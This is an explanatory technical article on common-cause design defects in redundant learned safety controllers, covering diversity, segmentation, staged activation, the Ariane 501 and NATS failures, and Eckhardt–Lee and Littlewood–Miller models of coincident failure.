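# Common-cause design defects in safety-critical learned controllers: diversity, segmentation and staged activation

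## What a common-cause design defect is

A safety-critical controller keeps a dangerous process within safe limits by reading sensors, computing commands and sending them to pumps, valves or brakes. Any single device can break, so engineers usually install several in parallel. Each parallel path, called a channel, can do the job alone, and a vote among the channels decides what the plant does. This arrangement, called redundancy, works well against breakdowns that affect one channel at a time, but not against a design mistake that all the channels share. Engineers call the failure of two or more channels from one shared cause a common-cause failure.

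In 1969, before control rooms used software, the US Atomic Energy Commission asked reactor manufacturers to search their designs for common-cause failures, according to *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), which Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff use to review digital control systems. The problem looked manageable in analogue equipment because engineers assumed that any common cause would be slow, such as corrosion or wear. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Protecting against Common Cause Failures in Digital I&C Systems* (2009) explains that this assumption no longer holds for systems that contain software ("I&C" stands for instrumentation and control). Identical code given identical inputs produces identical outputs, whether right or wrong. The same is true of a learned controller, whose rule for turning measurements into commands comes from data or from trial and reward and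 usually takes the form of a neural network.

### Three channels and one network

In an invented chemical plant, the reaction gives off heat, and 12 pumps carry coolant past the reactor vessel. A trained neural network sets the coolant flow. It runs in three channels, each with its own computer and sensors, and the pumps follow any command given by at least two channels. Two hundred plants run the same model. A demand is an event that requires the safety function, here a burst of heat that requires more coolant. A channel fails if it commands too little flow to keep the vessel below its temperature limit, and each channel fails on 1.1 of every 1,000 demands.

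Suppose first that all of those failures are independent random breakdowns, such as a burnt-out circuit board or a broken wire. The vote then goes wrong only if at least two channels are down on the same demand. With p = 0.0011 for each channel, the probability of this is 3p²(1 − p) + p³, or about 3.6 failures per million demands. That is roughly 300 times lower than the failure rate of a single channel.

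Now suppose that the hardware is perfect and the failures come from the network itself, of which the three channels hold identical copies. Given the same readings, all three command enough coolant on 998.9 of every 1,000 demands and too little on the other 1.1. When they command too little, the vote is unanimous and the vessel overheats, so the system fails exactly as often as a single channel would. Sensor noise can make the copies disagree only on demands at the very edge of the defect. The second and third channels therefore protect only against hardware failures such as burnt-out boards. If the channels differ somewhat, the system's failure rate falls between the two figures, and calculating it takes a probability model.

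If each of the 200 plants meets five demands, the fleet meets 1,000 in total and has about one failure on average. But failures may be clustered in time. A heatwave that produces the same rare combination of readings everywhere could make a large part of the fleet fail in one afternoon.

### From error to failure

*Nuclear Energy Agency's Consensus Position on the Common Cause Failure* (Garcia) sets out a sequence for nuclear regulators in which an error, such as a designer's mistake, may lead to a fault, a fault to a failure, a failure to a hazard and a hazard to harm. A design defect is a fault that every copy of a design carries. It can lie dormant for years, and it becomes a failure only when an input, an internal state or a particular moment triggers it.

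Writers on the subject define the terms differently. Laprie, in *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, puts "error" after "fault", so that activating a fault produces an error inside the system, and the error spreads until the system fails. Wood, Korsah and colleagues (2015), in *Taxonomy for Common-Cause Failure Vulnerability and Mitigation*, compared the main standards bodies' definitions and found that one body, the engineers' institute IEEE, uses "error" in four senses, which correspond roughly to error, fault, failure and human mistake. The nuclear order, which puts the error first, is more useful for tracing a defect from its origin, so "error" below always means the original mistake and "defect" means the resulting flaw in the product.

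Sources also disagree on whether design failures are random. One international standard that Wood and colleagues cite states that software failures occur randomly, because systems meet the triggers at random. The IAEA guide states that they are not, strictly speaking, random, because software behaves deterministically. Both are right, because the standard describes when triggers occur and the guide describes how software responds to them. The network in the coolant example does not wear out, and it always gives the same output for the same input. The figure of 1.1 in 1,000 is how often the plant triggers the defect, so a new supplier of raw materials could double it even if the network stayed the same.

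### A shared defect and a shared trigger

A design defect can make several channels fail together only if they all contain it and a trigger activates it in enough of them before anyone can repair the first failed channel. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao et al., 2022) instead distinguishes a shared failure cause from the "coupling mechanism" that ties the components to it. Separating defects from triggers is more useful for design because engineers can address either one. The IAEA considers avoiding common triggers as important as avoiding defects.

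A trigger can be a maintenance visit in which a technician puts two channels into the same untested state, a date such as 29 February, or a fire or power surge that hits every cabinet in a room. The most important trigger for controllers is the signal trajectory, the nuclear standards' term for the whole history of inputs, operator actions and internal states that determines what the system does next. A controller that has passed its tests will probably fail only on a trajectory that did not occur in testing or earlier operation.

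These conditions occurred together in two accidents. On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence, broke up and exploded. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) reported that the inquiry traced the loss to the simultaneous failure of the two inertial reference systems, which measure the rocket's attitude. One unit was active and the other was a backup with identical hardware and software, much of it carried over from Ariane 4. When the active unit stopped on a software exception, the main computer could not switch to the backup because it had stopped for the same reason during the previous 72-millisecond data cycle, according to the inquiry text on the Swedish university course page *Tema TTIT62*.

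In the second case, the defect took longer to cause a failure. NATS, the company that runs most of the UK's air traffic control, put a new system for converting flight plans into service in September 2018. It processed more than 15 million plans without causing a delay. Then, on 28 August 2023, it received a plan for a transatlantic flight with six particular attributes, which concerned two waypoints of the same name. The system would have processed the plan normally if any one of the six had been absent. With all six present, the software raised an exception and shut itself down. According to The Stack's *legacy airlines exposing the tech meltdown behind bank holiday flight chaos*, the backup had separate hardware, power and data feeds. But it applied the same logic to the same plan, so it shut down too, and automatic processing stopped for six hours.

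The company's investigators concluded that the combination would have been extremely difficult to predict and so lay outside the test programme. They also reported that the logic NATS intended would have handled the flight plan, but the manufacturer inadvertently left that part out of the code. Even if the combination was that hard to predict, checking the code against the intended logic could have caught the omission.

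### Failures that add up over time

In both accidents, the same or nearly the same input reached both copies within moments, but the definition doesn't require this. The IAEA counts failures as concurrent if the interval between them is too short for repair, and repair can't begin until somebody notices the failure. For standby equipment that is rarely needed, failures weeks apart may therefore count as concurrent.

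Suppose the coolant network has a second defect. If a sensor drops out at the wrong moment, the network's internal memory locks up and the channel keeps repeating its last command. On a calm day that command is about right, so no alarm sounds. Each channel has its own sensors, so the lock-ups come on different days and from different inputs. Suppose also that each channel locks up about once in 1,000 days, independently of the others, and that technicians test all three channels together and free any that are stuck. With a test every 10 days, two or more channels are stuck about 0.01% of the time. With a test every 100 days, this rises to about 0.9%, nearly ninety times as high. If a burst of heat arrives during one of those periods, a majority of the channels will be stuck, even though no two of them ever failed on the same input.

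### Loss of function and spurious operation

The frozen channels are an example of loss of function, in which the safety action does not occur when it is demanded. The opposite failure is spurious operation, a safety action without a demand. If a coolant controller drives all 12 pumps to full flow while the reactor is operating normally, it may stall the reaction or ruin the batch, and three identical copies of the controller will all vote for full flow.

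NRC reviewers assume that a loss of function coincides with an accident or lesser disturbance, because that is when the missing action matters. They treat spurious operation as an event that can itself cause an accident or disturbance. Spurious operation is conspicuous because equipment starts or stops for no reason, whereas a loss of function usually stays hidden until a test or an accident. The arithmetic of hidden failures therefore applies mainly to loss of function, though not to every case. The flight-plan system lost its function by stopping outright, so hidden failures could not slowly build up.

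Designers can't simply reduce both risks at once. A controller that reacts more readily will miss fewer demands but raise more false alarms, and the IAEA warns that using different designs side by side can add complexity and so increase the risk of spurious action. Failure is also harder to define for a learned controller because its output is often a quantity, such as a coolant flow that can be 5% low or 50% low. In the example, a command counts as a failure only if the vessel exceeds its temperature limit.

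### A defect with no faulty line

An engineer can usually locate the defect in a conventional program. Even in the flight-plan case, where the fault was an omission, NATS had a software fix in place within 21 days. A defect in a neural network can't be traced to a single wrong number, because thousands or millions of fitted numbers act together to produce the network's commands.

The definition must therefore start from behaviour. Let x be a situation the controller may meet, including the recent history of its inputs, let f(x) be the command it gives, and let R be the requirement that the plant must satisfy. The design defect is the set D of all situations x in which f(x) breaks R. A trigger is a situation in D, and the failure rate is the probability that a demand falls inside D, which is 0.0011 in the example. Every copy of the network has the same D, which is why the vote among the three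 copies was unanimous. The defect comes from an earlier error, such as a season missing from the training records, a simulator with the wrong pump characteristics, or a reward that favours saving electricity and hardly penalises brief overheating.

This slightly stretches definitions that nuclear engineers wrote for hardware and programmed logic. The IAEA's list of ways software can come to work incorrectly already includes testing that left out the signal trajectory that would reveal the fault. D is a set of such trajectories, and testing finds it only when a test demand falls within it. A campaign of 1,000 demands, drawn at random from those the plant meets in operation, would miss the example's defect about one time in three.

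R is harder to specify. Engineers often train a controller because nobody can write down the correct coolant flow for every state of the reactor. They can avoid much of this problem by stating a requirement on the plant, such as "the vessel stays below its temperature limit", which separates acceptable outcomes from unacceptable ones even when nobody knows the ideal flow. But the requirement covers only what somebody thought to require. If the network holds the temperature down by cooling so abruptly that the vessel cracks, it has still met the written limit, and D is empty when measured against that limit. *Dependability and its Threats* (Avizienis, Laprie and Randell) counts this as a failure, because its definition includes cases where the specification did not adequately describe the system's function. The defect is then in R, and every controller that engineers train or check against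 R may share it, however different the networks are.

### Three places to intervene

Diversity means deliberate difference between channels. If three networks have different defects, a two-of-three vote fails only where the defects of at least two overlap. The IAEA calls diversity the principal means of avoiding common faults, but notes that it is awkward to decide what to do when two diverse systems disagree. EPRI, the research institute of the US electricity industry, adds that diversity is of limited value against errors in the requirements, which diverse channels can share.

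Segmentation limits the effects of a defect without removing it. If one controller commands four of the 12 pumps, a wrong command from it leaves the other eight running properly, provided that their controllers do not fail on the same burst of heat. Three identical networks with four pumps each would gain very little, because they would share the defect. The NRC lists segmentation among the features that can contribute to defence in depth. Its assessment procedure is to postulate a common-cause failure and examine whether the plant copes, and the designer has to show there that the partition helps.

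Staged activation limits how many copies of the controller are exposed before somebody notices the defect, but it doesn't change the defect or its reach inside a plant. The IAEA suggests starting units at different times, so that a failure triggered by elapsed running time affects one unit at a time, and maintaining or resetting them at different times for similar reasons. For the coolant fleet, staged activation would mean installing a new model at ten plants before the other 190. How much this helps depends on whether the defect appears at those ten plants before the wider release. If each plant meets ten demands in that time, the chance that the defect appears is only about one in ten.

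## Finding what redundant learned controllers share

Engineers have to know what the channels have in common before they can make them different, divide up what they control or stagger their start. Channels that failed independently would need less testing. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) does the arithmetic for parallel networks that fail as a system only when all of them are wrong at once. If two such networks failed independently, engineers could support a claim of one failure per million demands by showing that each network fails at most once per thousand. A shared simulator or sensor breaks that assumption, and engineers could not detect this from the networks' separate failure rates.

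### The gap in 2019 and later work

Zhang and Li (2019), in *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software*, reviewed 83 papers published between 2011 and 2018. They sorted the papers by the properties that IEC 61508-3, the software part of an international safety standard, specifies for each stage of development. No paper fell under defence against common-cause failure, and none of the reviewed methods could identify the common-cause failure modes of neural control software or defend against them.

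DeepXplore, one of the tools in their review, runs several networks with the same task on the same inputs and keeps the inputs on which they disagree. If a failed sensor leads every network to the same wrong answer, the tool produces no test case. Any method that looks for faults by comparing channels with each other misses errors that all the channels share, and so does voting.

Later researchers filled parts of the gap. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) adapts failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways a part can fail and trace causes and effects, for trained models. The causes then include limits in the training data or the architecture. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds an observable signal and a control for each failure mode. In *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*,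 Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025) put the failure of a learned component into a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes with probabilities attached, and combined the network with a detector that checks whether live inputs have drifted from the training data. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) addresses redundancy most directly and warns that parallel components lose some of their benefit when the same factors influence them.

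All of this helps to organise an analysis, but a Bayesian network can include only the shared causes that somebody has already thought of, so the analyst still has to look for others.

### How to make the inventory

The analyst starts from the files and devices installed in each channel and identifies them by serial number or checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents. Names are unreliable because two files with different names may be identical. For each channel, the analyst then works back from the command to the written requirement and records the original source of every ingredient, since two teams may hold differently named data sets that come from the same month of recordings.

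When the channels share an ingredient, or have ingredients derived from a common source, the analyst writes down a defect it could have introduced into each channel, what would trigger that defect, and a record that would reveal it. If the record is missing, it is safer to count the ingredient as shared.

The framework that Garcia describes for nuclear regulators already covers software tools and supporting data, which for a learned controller would include the simulator and the training set. It also calls for a review after any change that might affect common-cause failure. Garcia's example is a revised device that keeps its model number but contains software for the first time.

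### Causes that enter before and during training

The review starts with the requirement, because an omission there can affect every channel. The reward for an automatic braking system might penalise collisions with vehicles and pedestrians but not with a load that has fallen off a lorry. A fallen load would then trigger the shared defect, and separately trained networks could all drive into it. A reviewer can find the omission by checking each hazard on the hazard list against the requirement and the reward code.

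Training data and labels can also give redundant channels the same defect. If one contractor labelled the recordings for all the channels and marked grey tarpaulins as road surface, each network may learn the mistake, and a tarpaulin on the road would then trigger it in all of them. The records to check are the labelling instructions, the origin and dates of the recordings, and a count of examples for each operating condition, where a missing season appears as a zero.

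A simulator affects every controller that trains in it. If simulated tyres grip wet roads too well, any type of network will score best by braking too late in the rain. Engineers usually write a validation report that compares simulated with measured stopping distances, but it reveals the error only if it covers wet roads and the version of the simulator that the teams used.

Teams may also adapt a pretrained base model, a network that someone else has trained on a large general data set. A weakness in the base model, such as poor detection of pedestrians at night, may carry over to every controller adapted from it and go unnoticed until a pedestrian appears in the dark. Checksums of the starting weights show whether two channels started from the same base model. Finding the weakness requires a description of the base model's training data, which the supplier may not publish.

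*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), on the road-vehicle safety standard, lists the network's topology and the learning algorithm among the possible sources of faults specific to machine learning. If every channel has a ten-second input window, they may all fail to detect a leak that develops over ten minutes. The training configuration files contain such settings. The paper also argues that existing failure analysis applies to a trained component, because it still fails in the ordinary way, by giving a wrong output for some input. This is reasonable for a single component, but with redundant channels the origin of the fault matters as much as the wrong output, because it determines which other channels have the same fault.

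A shared test set can miss the same defect in every channel, and any situation the tests leave out can later trigger it. The test set can introduce a defect into a channel only if the team also tunes its network on the results. Coverage tables show which situations are missing, and the log of test runs shows how often each team adjusted its network after seeing a score.

### Causes that enter after training

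A compiler translates the trained network for the channel's processor, often into a less precise numerical format that saves time and memory. Some conversions cap values at the largest one in a calibration sample. The controller's response then stops growing even when an extreme event requires a stronger one. Engineers can find the compiler and format in the build logs, and can run the network on extreme inputs before and after conversion to see whether the outputs differ.

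Redundant controllers can depend on the same sensor or on separate sensors affected by the same conditions. *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2019) describes two networks that use one camera, where a corrupted image may make both fail. Two separate cameras would still both be exposed to fog and low sun. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, using different sensing principles can often reduce such common influences but cannot eliminate them entirely. Preprocessing code may add another defect, such as a filter that removes a sudden but real jump in pressure. Tracing signal diagrams back to the physical instrument shows what the channels share, and comparing raw and filtered recordings of the same event shows what the filter removes.

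The runtime is everything that executes the network. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (2024) divides AI systems into service, model, framework, toolkit, platform and infrastructure layers, which an analyst can work through in order. If all the channels use a library that leaks memory and start on the same day, they could all stop after about the same number of hours. An analyst can find the shared library by comparing the channels' version lists, and can find the leak in memory logs from long test runs. Garcia's list of causes also includes electrical supply and ventilation, which are easy to forget when analysing software.

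The update channel can deliver one faulty model or settings file to every controller in a plant or fleet. Either the installation or the first demand after it may trigger a failure. A deployment log that records each file's checksum, delivery time and destination shows which controllers received the faulty file.

### Underspecification

The inventory does not show whether separately trained networks will fail on the same demands. Engineers usually judge a trained model on held-out data, which are examples they kept back from the same source as the training data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can return many models with equally good held-out scores. Which of these models it returns depends on arbitrary details, such as the random seed that sets the starting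 weights.

The team trained models that differed only in such details and ran them on stress tests, which probe behaviour that the held-out score does not cover. A stress test might add noise to images or report results separately for different groups of patients. In all the production-grade systems the team used, from computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records, models with nearly the same held-out score diverged on the stress tests.

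Networks that score equally well can rely on different signals, which can help a redundant system. Suppose that in the coolant plant's records, the vessel temperature and the feed rate of raw material always rise together before a burst of heat. One network may come to rely on temperature and another on feed rate, and both will score well. When a contaminated batch heats up at a normal feed rate, only the network that relies on feed rate fails. But nobody chose that difference, and with other seeds both networks might rely on feed rate and fail together. Equal scores mean that the two networks' defect sets D are about equally probable under test conditions, but they don't measure how much the sets overlap.

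D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with structural failure, in which the training data favour the wrong pattern. Their example is a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had marked the lesions they judged cancerous. Relying on the ink improved the network's score, so retraining with a new seed would probably not remove the dependence. If all failures were structural, two identically trained models would have the same defects.

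Underspecification can also make channels fail together if something they share narrows the arbitrary choice between equally good solutions. The paper notes that the optimisation procedure may make some patterns easier to learn than others. Three teams that use the same procedure or base model could therefore settle on the same easy pattern, even though equally good alternatives exist. Changing the procedure for one channel might lead it to a different pattern. That won't help if the simulator they share is wrong, and the channels will probably keep failing together until somebody corrects the simulator or trains one of them without it.

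The experiment suggests that engineers can investigate a controller's failures by retraining it with several seeds and running all the copies on the same stress tests. Failures that differ between copies point to underspecification, while failures common to all copies point to a shared ingredient, which engineers can look for by changing one ingredient at a time. The stress tests must contain the trigger, and their correct answers must not come from the suspect ingredient. For example, if the shared simulator is faulty, every copy would pass the tests it generates.

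### Ariane 501

The software routine that stopped the two identical inertial units on the first Ariane 5 served no purpose on that rocket. Lions (1996), in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, the report of the inquiry board he chaired, explains that the routine aligned each unit before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that the launch team could restart the countdown quickly after a late hold, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 used a different launch preparation, but the project kept the routine for commonality with Ariane 4.

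The routine converted a number related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit floating-point format to a 16-bit integer, which can hold values only up to 32,767. Engineers had found seven variables that might overflow in such conversions. They protected four and left three unprotected, including this one, to limit the computer's workload. They reasoned that these three were either physically limited or had a large safety margin.

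That held for Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. The number exceeded its limit 36.7 seconds after the start of the ignition sequence, and the backup unit shut itself down, as its specification required after any exception. The active unit shut down 0.05 seconds later and sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer then swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the rocket broke up.

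Checking the requirements entry in the inventory would have exposed this defect. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification, and a reviewer comparing the specification with the new flight conditions would have noticed the omission. The reviewer could have found the unprotected conversion through the entry for numerical format, but would have needed the trajectory to see that it was dangerous. Checking the test-set entry would also have shown that engineers had replaced both units with software stand-ins in the simulations of the complete flight. After the accident, investigators reproduced the failure by running the units' software with the actual trajectory.

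A team that moves a trained controller to a new plant takes a similar risk if nobody compares the new plant's operating range with the training data.

### The UK flight-plan failure

The plan that stopped the UK system in August 2023 was for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris and complied with international rules. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) describes how Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, converted the plan to a standard format and added waypoints. The UK software then searched for the points where the flight would enter and leave UK airspace. It found the entry point but rejected two candidates for the exit point because the airline's original plan did not contain them.

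The next candidate was Deauville in France, which has the code DVL. The original plan contained DVL, but there it stood for Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The software accepted the match, which produced a route whose exit point from UK airspace came long before its entry point. The software then raised an exception and disconnected itself. The backup repeated the search and did the same, all within about 20 seconds.

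Processing capacity fell from about 800 flight plans an hour to about 60, which staff typed in by hand. The disruption affected more than 700,000 people, and the review panel put the likely total cost at £75 million to £100 million. Restarting the software and then the servers did not help. According to NATS, the manufacturer found from the logs that one message was arriving repeatedly, and the system recovered after staff isolated that message.

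A reviewer checking the requirements entry could have caught this case too. The logic missing from the code was in a NATS guide to route translation, but not every step in that guide had become a formal requirement. A trained controller would have no missing line of code to find, so the reviewer would have to compare the guide with the training examples and the tests.

The entry for sensors and preprocessing, applied here to incoming messages, would have shown in advance that the backup received the same input as the primary system, and the version list would have shown that it ran the same software. The backup therefore offered no protection against a defect in the translation logic.

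The test-set entry is less decisive because NATS had already tested with large volumes of historic and simulated flight plans. But the industry knew well that more than 3,000 waypoints worldwide share their code with another, and testers could have built cases around such duplicates.

### Nuclear operating experience

US nuclear plants must report safety-significant events to the regulator, and those reports give some indication of how common these failures are, which two cases can't. *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (Liu, Ma and Lane, 2026) cites an earlier count by Brookhaven National Laboratory for 2005 to 2015. The count covered 618 reports and found 97 relevant digital events, of which 18 were potential or confirmed common-cause failures.

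For 2016 to 2023, Liu and his colleagues found 43 digital events among 1,580 reports, 23 related to hardware and 20 to software. Digital failures accounted for 19 unexpected reactor shutdowns, about 5.6% of all such shutdowns. The digital share of all reports rose from 1.37% in 2016 to 5.56% in 2023. Without a count of the digital devices in service, nobody can tell whether the equipment became less reliable or more widespread.

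The team also searched a broader industry database and identified 636 potentially digital events between 1997 and 2023. The cause was unknown for 88.5% of the hardware-related events and 61.2% of the software-related ones. Neither source consistently gives operating hours, numbers of demands or numbers of devices, so the Brookhaven figure of 18 in 97 is not the probability that a digital failure will affect several channels. It may well overstate that probability, because plants report significant events, and a failure in several channels is more likely to be significant. Liu and colleagues conclude that the data are good enough for classifying events but not yet for routinely estimating failure rates.

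The study also recommends distinguishing failures of redundant digital channels from single digital failures that disable several pumps, plant systems or operator displays. An inventory of what the redundant channels share covers only the first kind. To find the second, an analyst has to trace commands from the controller to the equipment. None of the component types in the study is a trained model, so the records suggest failure modes to look for in learned controllers, such as lock-up and loss of communication, but not how often to expect them.

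### The coolant plant's inventory

Suppose the owner of the coolant plant replaces the three copies of the network with networks from three different teams. Each team starts from random weights and chooses its own architecture, compiler and processor. But all three train their networks in the owner's simulator, where the pumps reach full flow in 4 seconds, while the worn pumps in the real plant take 9. All three networks therefore learn to start the pumps too late for a fast burst of heat. The acceptance tests come from the same simulator, so running more of them would not reveal the defect.

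The three channels have separate temperature sensors but read one flow meter on the main coolant pipe. If deposits make the meter read high, every network commands too little extra flow. Comparing the networks' outputs would miss both problems because the networks agree, but the pump records and the signal diagram would reveal them.

The inventory also shows less obvious overlaps. Channels A and B use the same 8-bit number format, and two channels are enough to decide the vote, so a defect in both can overheat the vessel.

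| Entry | What the channels share | Possible defect | Trigger | Record to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement or reward | The written temperature limit; each team wrote its own reward | No limit on how fast the vessel cools | A burst of heat while the coolant is very cold | Hazard list beside the requirement |
| Training data and labels | One list of raw materials behind all the simulated runs | No examples of a more reactive material | First delivery from a new supplier | Materials list beside purchasing records |
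| Simulator | The same simulator | Pumps start too late | A fast burst of heat with worn pumps | Measured and simulated pump start-ups |
| Pretrained base model | Nothing found | – | – | Checksums of the starting weights |
| Architecture and training method | Nothing found | – | – | Training configuration files |
| Test set | 1,000 acceptance demands from the shared simulator | The late pump start passes every test | The same fast burst of heat | Origin of each test case |
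| Compiler and numerical format | An 8-bit format in A and B | Flow commands stop rising above a certain value | A burst larger than any in the calibration sample | Build logs; outputs before and after conversion |
| Sensors and preprocessing | One flow meter | Too little extra flow when the meter reads high | Deposits in the meter, then a burst of heat | Signal diagram; calibration history |
| Runtime | One ventilation unit for all three computers | Processors slow down and commands arrive late | A heatwave | Ventilation drawings; processor temperature logs |
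| Update channel | One maintenance laptop | The same wrong settings file in every channel | The maintenance visit, or the next demand | Deployment log with checksums and times |

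## Calculating how often diverse channels fail together

An inventory lists the defects that redundant channels may share, but engineers also need to know how often those defects will make the channels fail together. Researchers developed the main probability models for this in the 1980s, for systems that run several programs, or versions, written by separate teams to the same specification. The calculation can also treat a separately trained network as a version.

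### Independence

Suppose version A fails on a share p_A of demands and version B on a share p_B. If the failures are statistically independent, one version's failure does not change the chance that the other fails, and both fail together on a share p_A × p_B. A coolant network fails on 1.1 of every 1,000 demands, so two independent ones would fail together on about 1.2 of every million. A two-of-three vote would fail on about 3.6 per million, the same rate as for random breakdowns.

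*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies the same rule to stacked AI safety techniques. If their failures were independent, ten techniques that each fail one time in ten would all fail together once in ten billion times.

The assumption that channels fail independently is plausible for hardware breakdowns. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) accept it for processors with separate housings, power supplies and shielding. They reject it for design errors, which come from human reasoning, because nobody has a physical argument that two teams' mistakes are unrelated.

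### The Eckhardt–Lee model

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that versions can fail together more often than independence predicts, even if the teams never communicate. It models developing a version as drawing one at random from the population of all versions that teams might produce from one specification. For each demand x, let θ(x) be the share of this population that fails on x. Later writers call θ the difficulty function because a high value means that most teams would get that demand wrong.

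Two separate teams make two independent draws, so on a given demand x both versions fail with probability θ(x)². The rate at which they fail together in operation is the average of θ² over all demands, weighted by how often each occurs:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

Here E[θ] is the average failure rate of one version, so the first term is the independence result. The second term, the variance of θ, is positive unless every demand is equally difficult, apart from demands that practically never occur. When difficulty varies, one version's failure is evidence that the demand was hard, which makes the other version more likely to have failed too.

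In the coolant plant, suppose that separate teams train networks by the same method. On 99% of demands, one network in 10,000 fails. The remaining 1% are bursts of heat with an unusual chemical cause, and on those one network in ten fails. Then:

- E[θ] = 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻³
- E[θ²] = 0.99 × 0.0001² + 0.01 × 0.1² ≈ 1.0 × 10⁻⁴
- E[θ]² ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁶

A pair therefore fails together about 83 times as often as it would under independence, and almost all of these joint failures occur on the hard 1%. A two-of-three vote fails on demand x with probability 3θ² − 2θ³, which averages 2.8 × 10⁻⁴, against 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ under independence. Voting therefore reduces the failure probability of a single network by a factor of about 4, rather than the 300 expected under independence.

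Eckhardt and Lee worked through a similar case, in which θ was zero on about 99% of inputs and never above 0.1. A majority vote needed 17 versions to bring its failure rate below one in a billion, while the independence formula predicted five. Adding versions can also make a system worse. If 60% of the population fails on some demand, a vote among three versions fails on it 64.8% of the time, and a vote among very many versions almost always fails. This could happen in the coolant plant if all the teams train in a simulator with the wrong pump speed, because nearly every network would then fail on a fast burst.

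Difficulty can also vary because of the task itself. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, describes programs that switch an output on if any one of several conditions holds. A mistake in evaluating one condition affects the output only when all the others are false, which happens on the same demands in every version. Suppose two versions make independent internal mistakes at rates a and b, and mistakes are visible on a share s of demands. The versions then fail at rates sa and sb, and fail together at rate sab. Multiplying their failure rates gives s²ab, so the true joint rate is 1/s times that product, or 100 times if s is 1%. A coolant controller may have the same problem, because too little flow does no harm while the vessel is cold, and every network's mistakes become visible once the vessel is warm.

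### The Littlewood–Miller model

If two teams use the same method, they find the same demands hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods, for example different programming languages or test procedures. Each method has its own population of versions and so its own difficulty function, and a pair with one version from each method fails together at the rate

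P(both fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the same demands tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if demands that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. A negative covariance makes joint failures rarer than they would be if the two failed independently.

Suppose method B is as reliable as method A, but a different 1% of demands is hard for it. On either method's hard demands, a network from that method fails with probability 0.1 and a network from the other with probability 0.0001. One network from each method then fail together at a rate of 2.1 × 10⁻⁷, which is about a sixth of the rate if their failures were independent and nearly 500 times lower than the rate for two networks from method A.

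This advantage disappears quickly if the hard demands overlap. If the methods share 1% of their hard demands, as they would on average if each set were placed at random, they fail together exactly as often as independence predicts. With a 10% overlap, they fail together about eight times as often. To claim a negative covariance, an engineer would therefore have to show that the two methods share almost no hard demands. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, saw no way to justify such a claim for a real system.

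| Coolant channels | Both channels of a pair fail, per million demands | Two-of-three vote fails, per million demands |
|---|---|---|
| Identical copies | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| Separately trained networks, one method | 100 | 280 |
| Independent failures | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| A different method for each channel, no shared hard demands | 0.21 | 0.63 |

A vote with two networks from method A and one from method B fails about 100 times per million, because the two A networks can outvote the other. Littlewood and Miller found that for systems that fail only when every version fails, it is best, other things being equal, to spread the versions as evenly as possible over the available methods. They found no comparably simple rule for two-of-three votes, where diversity can make failure more likely. For example, three rare kinds of burst might each make up one demand in 1,000, with network A failing on the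 first and second kinds, B on the second and third, and C on the first and third. Each network would fail on two demands in 1,000, but the vote would fail on all three kinds, or three demands in 1,000, so three copies of A would be safer.

A method's average quality also matters. If method B's networks fail on 20% of the demands that are hard for A, an A–B pair is worse than two A networks, even if the demands hardest for B are different.

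### Particular networks

The difficulty function θ describes an average over the networks that teams might have trained, whereas a plant runs particular ones. Two very different populations of networks can have the same θ. In one, each network fails on its own random tenth of the hard demands, and nearly every pair fails together about 100 times per million demands. In the other, one network in ten fails on all the hard demands and the rest fail on none. In that population, 99 pairs in 100 never fail together on a hard demand, but the other one does so 10,000 times per million demands. The average is the same in both populations, but an owner who has to show that a particular plant is safe needs to know which kind of pair that plant has.

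For a particular pair, the joint failure rate is the probability that a demand falls in both defect sets, D_A and D_B. Engineers rarely know these sets, but they can often measure each network's failure rate on each class of demand. Littlewood and colleagues suggest multiplying the two rates within each class, weighting the product by how common the class is, and adding the results. They expect versions to fail together more often than independence predicts even within a class, so a regulator can treat this sum as the lowest joint failure rate that a designer may claim.

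If the coolant engineers separate the hard bursts from the ordinary ones, the sum is 100 per million. The sum stays at 1.2 per million if they instead divide the demands into day and night and hard bursts are equally common in both. So the limit is informative only if someone already suspects what makes a demand hard.

### The beta factor

Analysts who assess whole plants often use a simpler measure, the beta factor β, which is the share of a channel's failures that are common to its group of channels. If Q is a channel's total failure rate, the common part is βQ and the independent part is (1 − β)Q. For two coolant networks produced by the same method, the probability that both fail is 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ and the probability that a given one fails is 1.1 × 10⁻³, so β is about 0.09. In the Eckhardt–Lee model, this is also the probability that the second network fails given that the first has failed.

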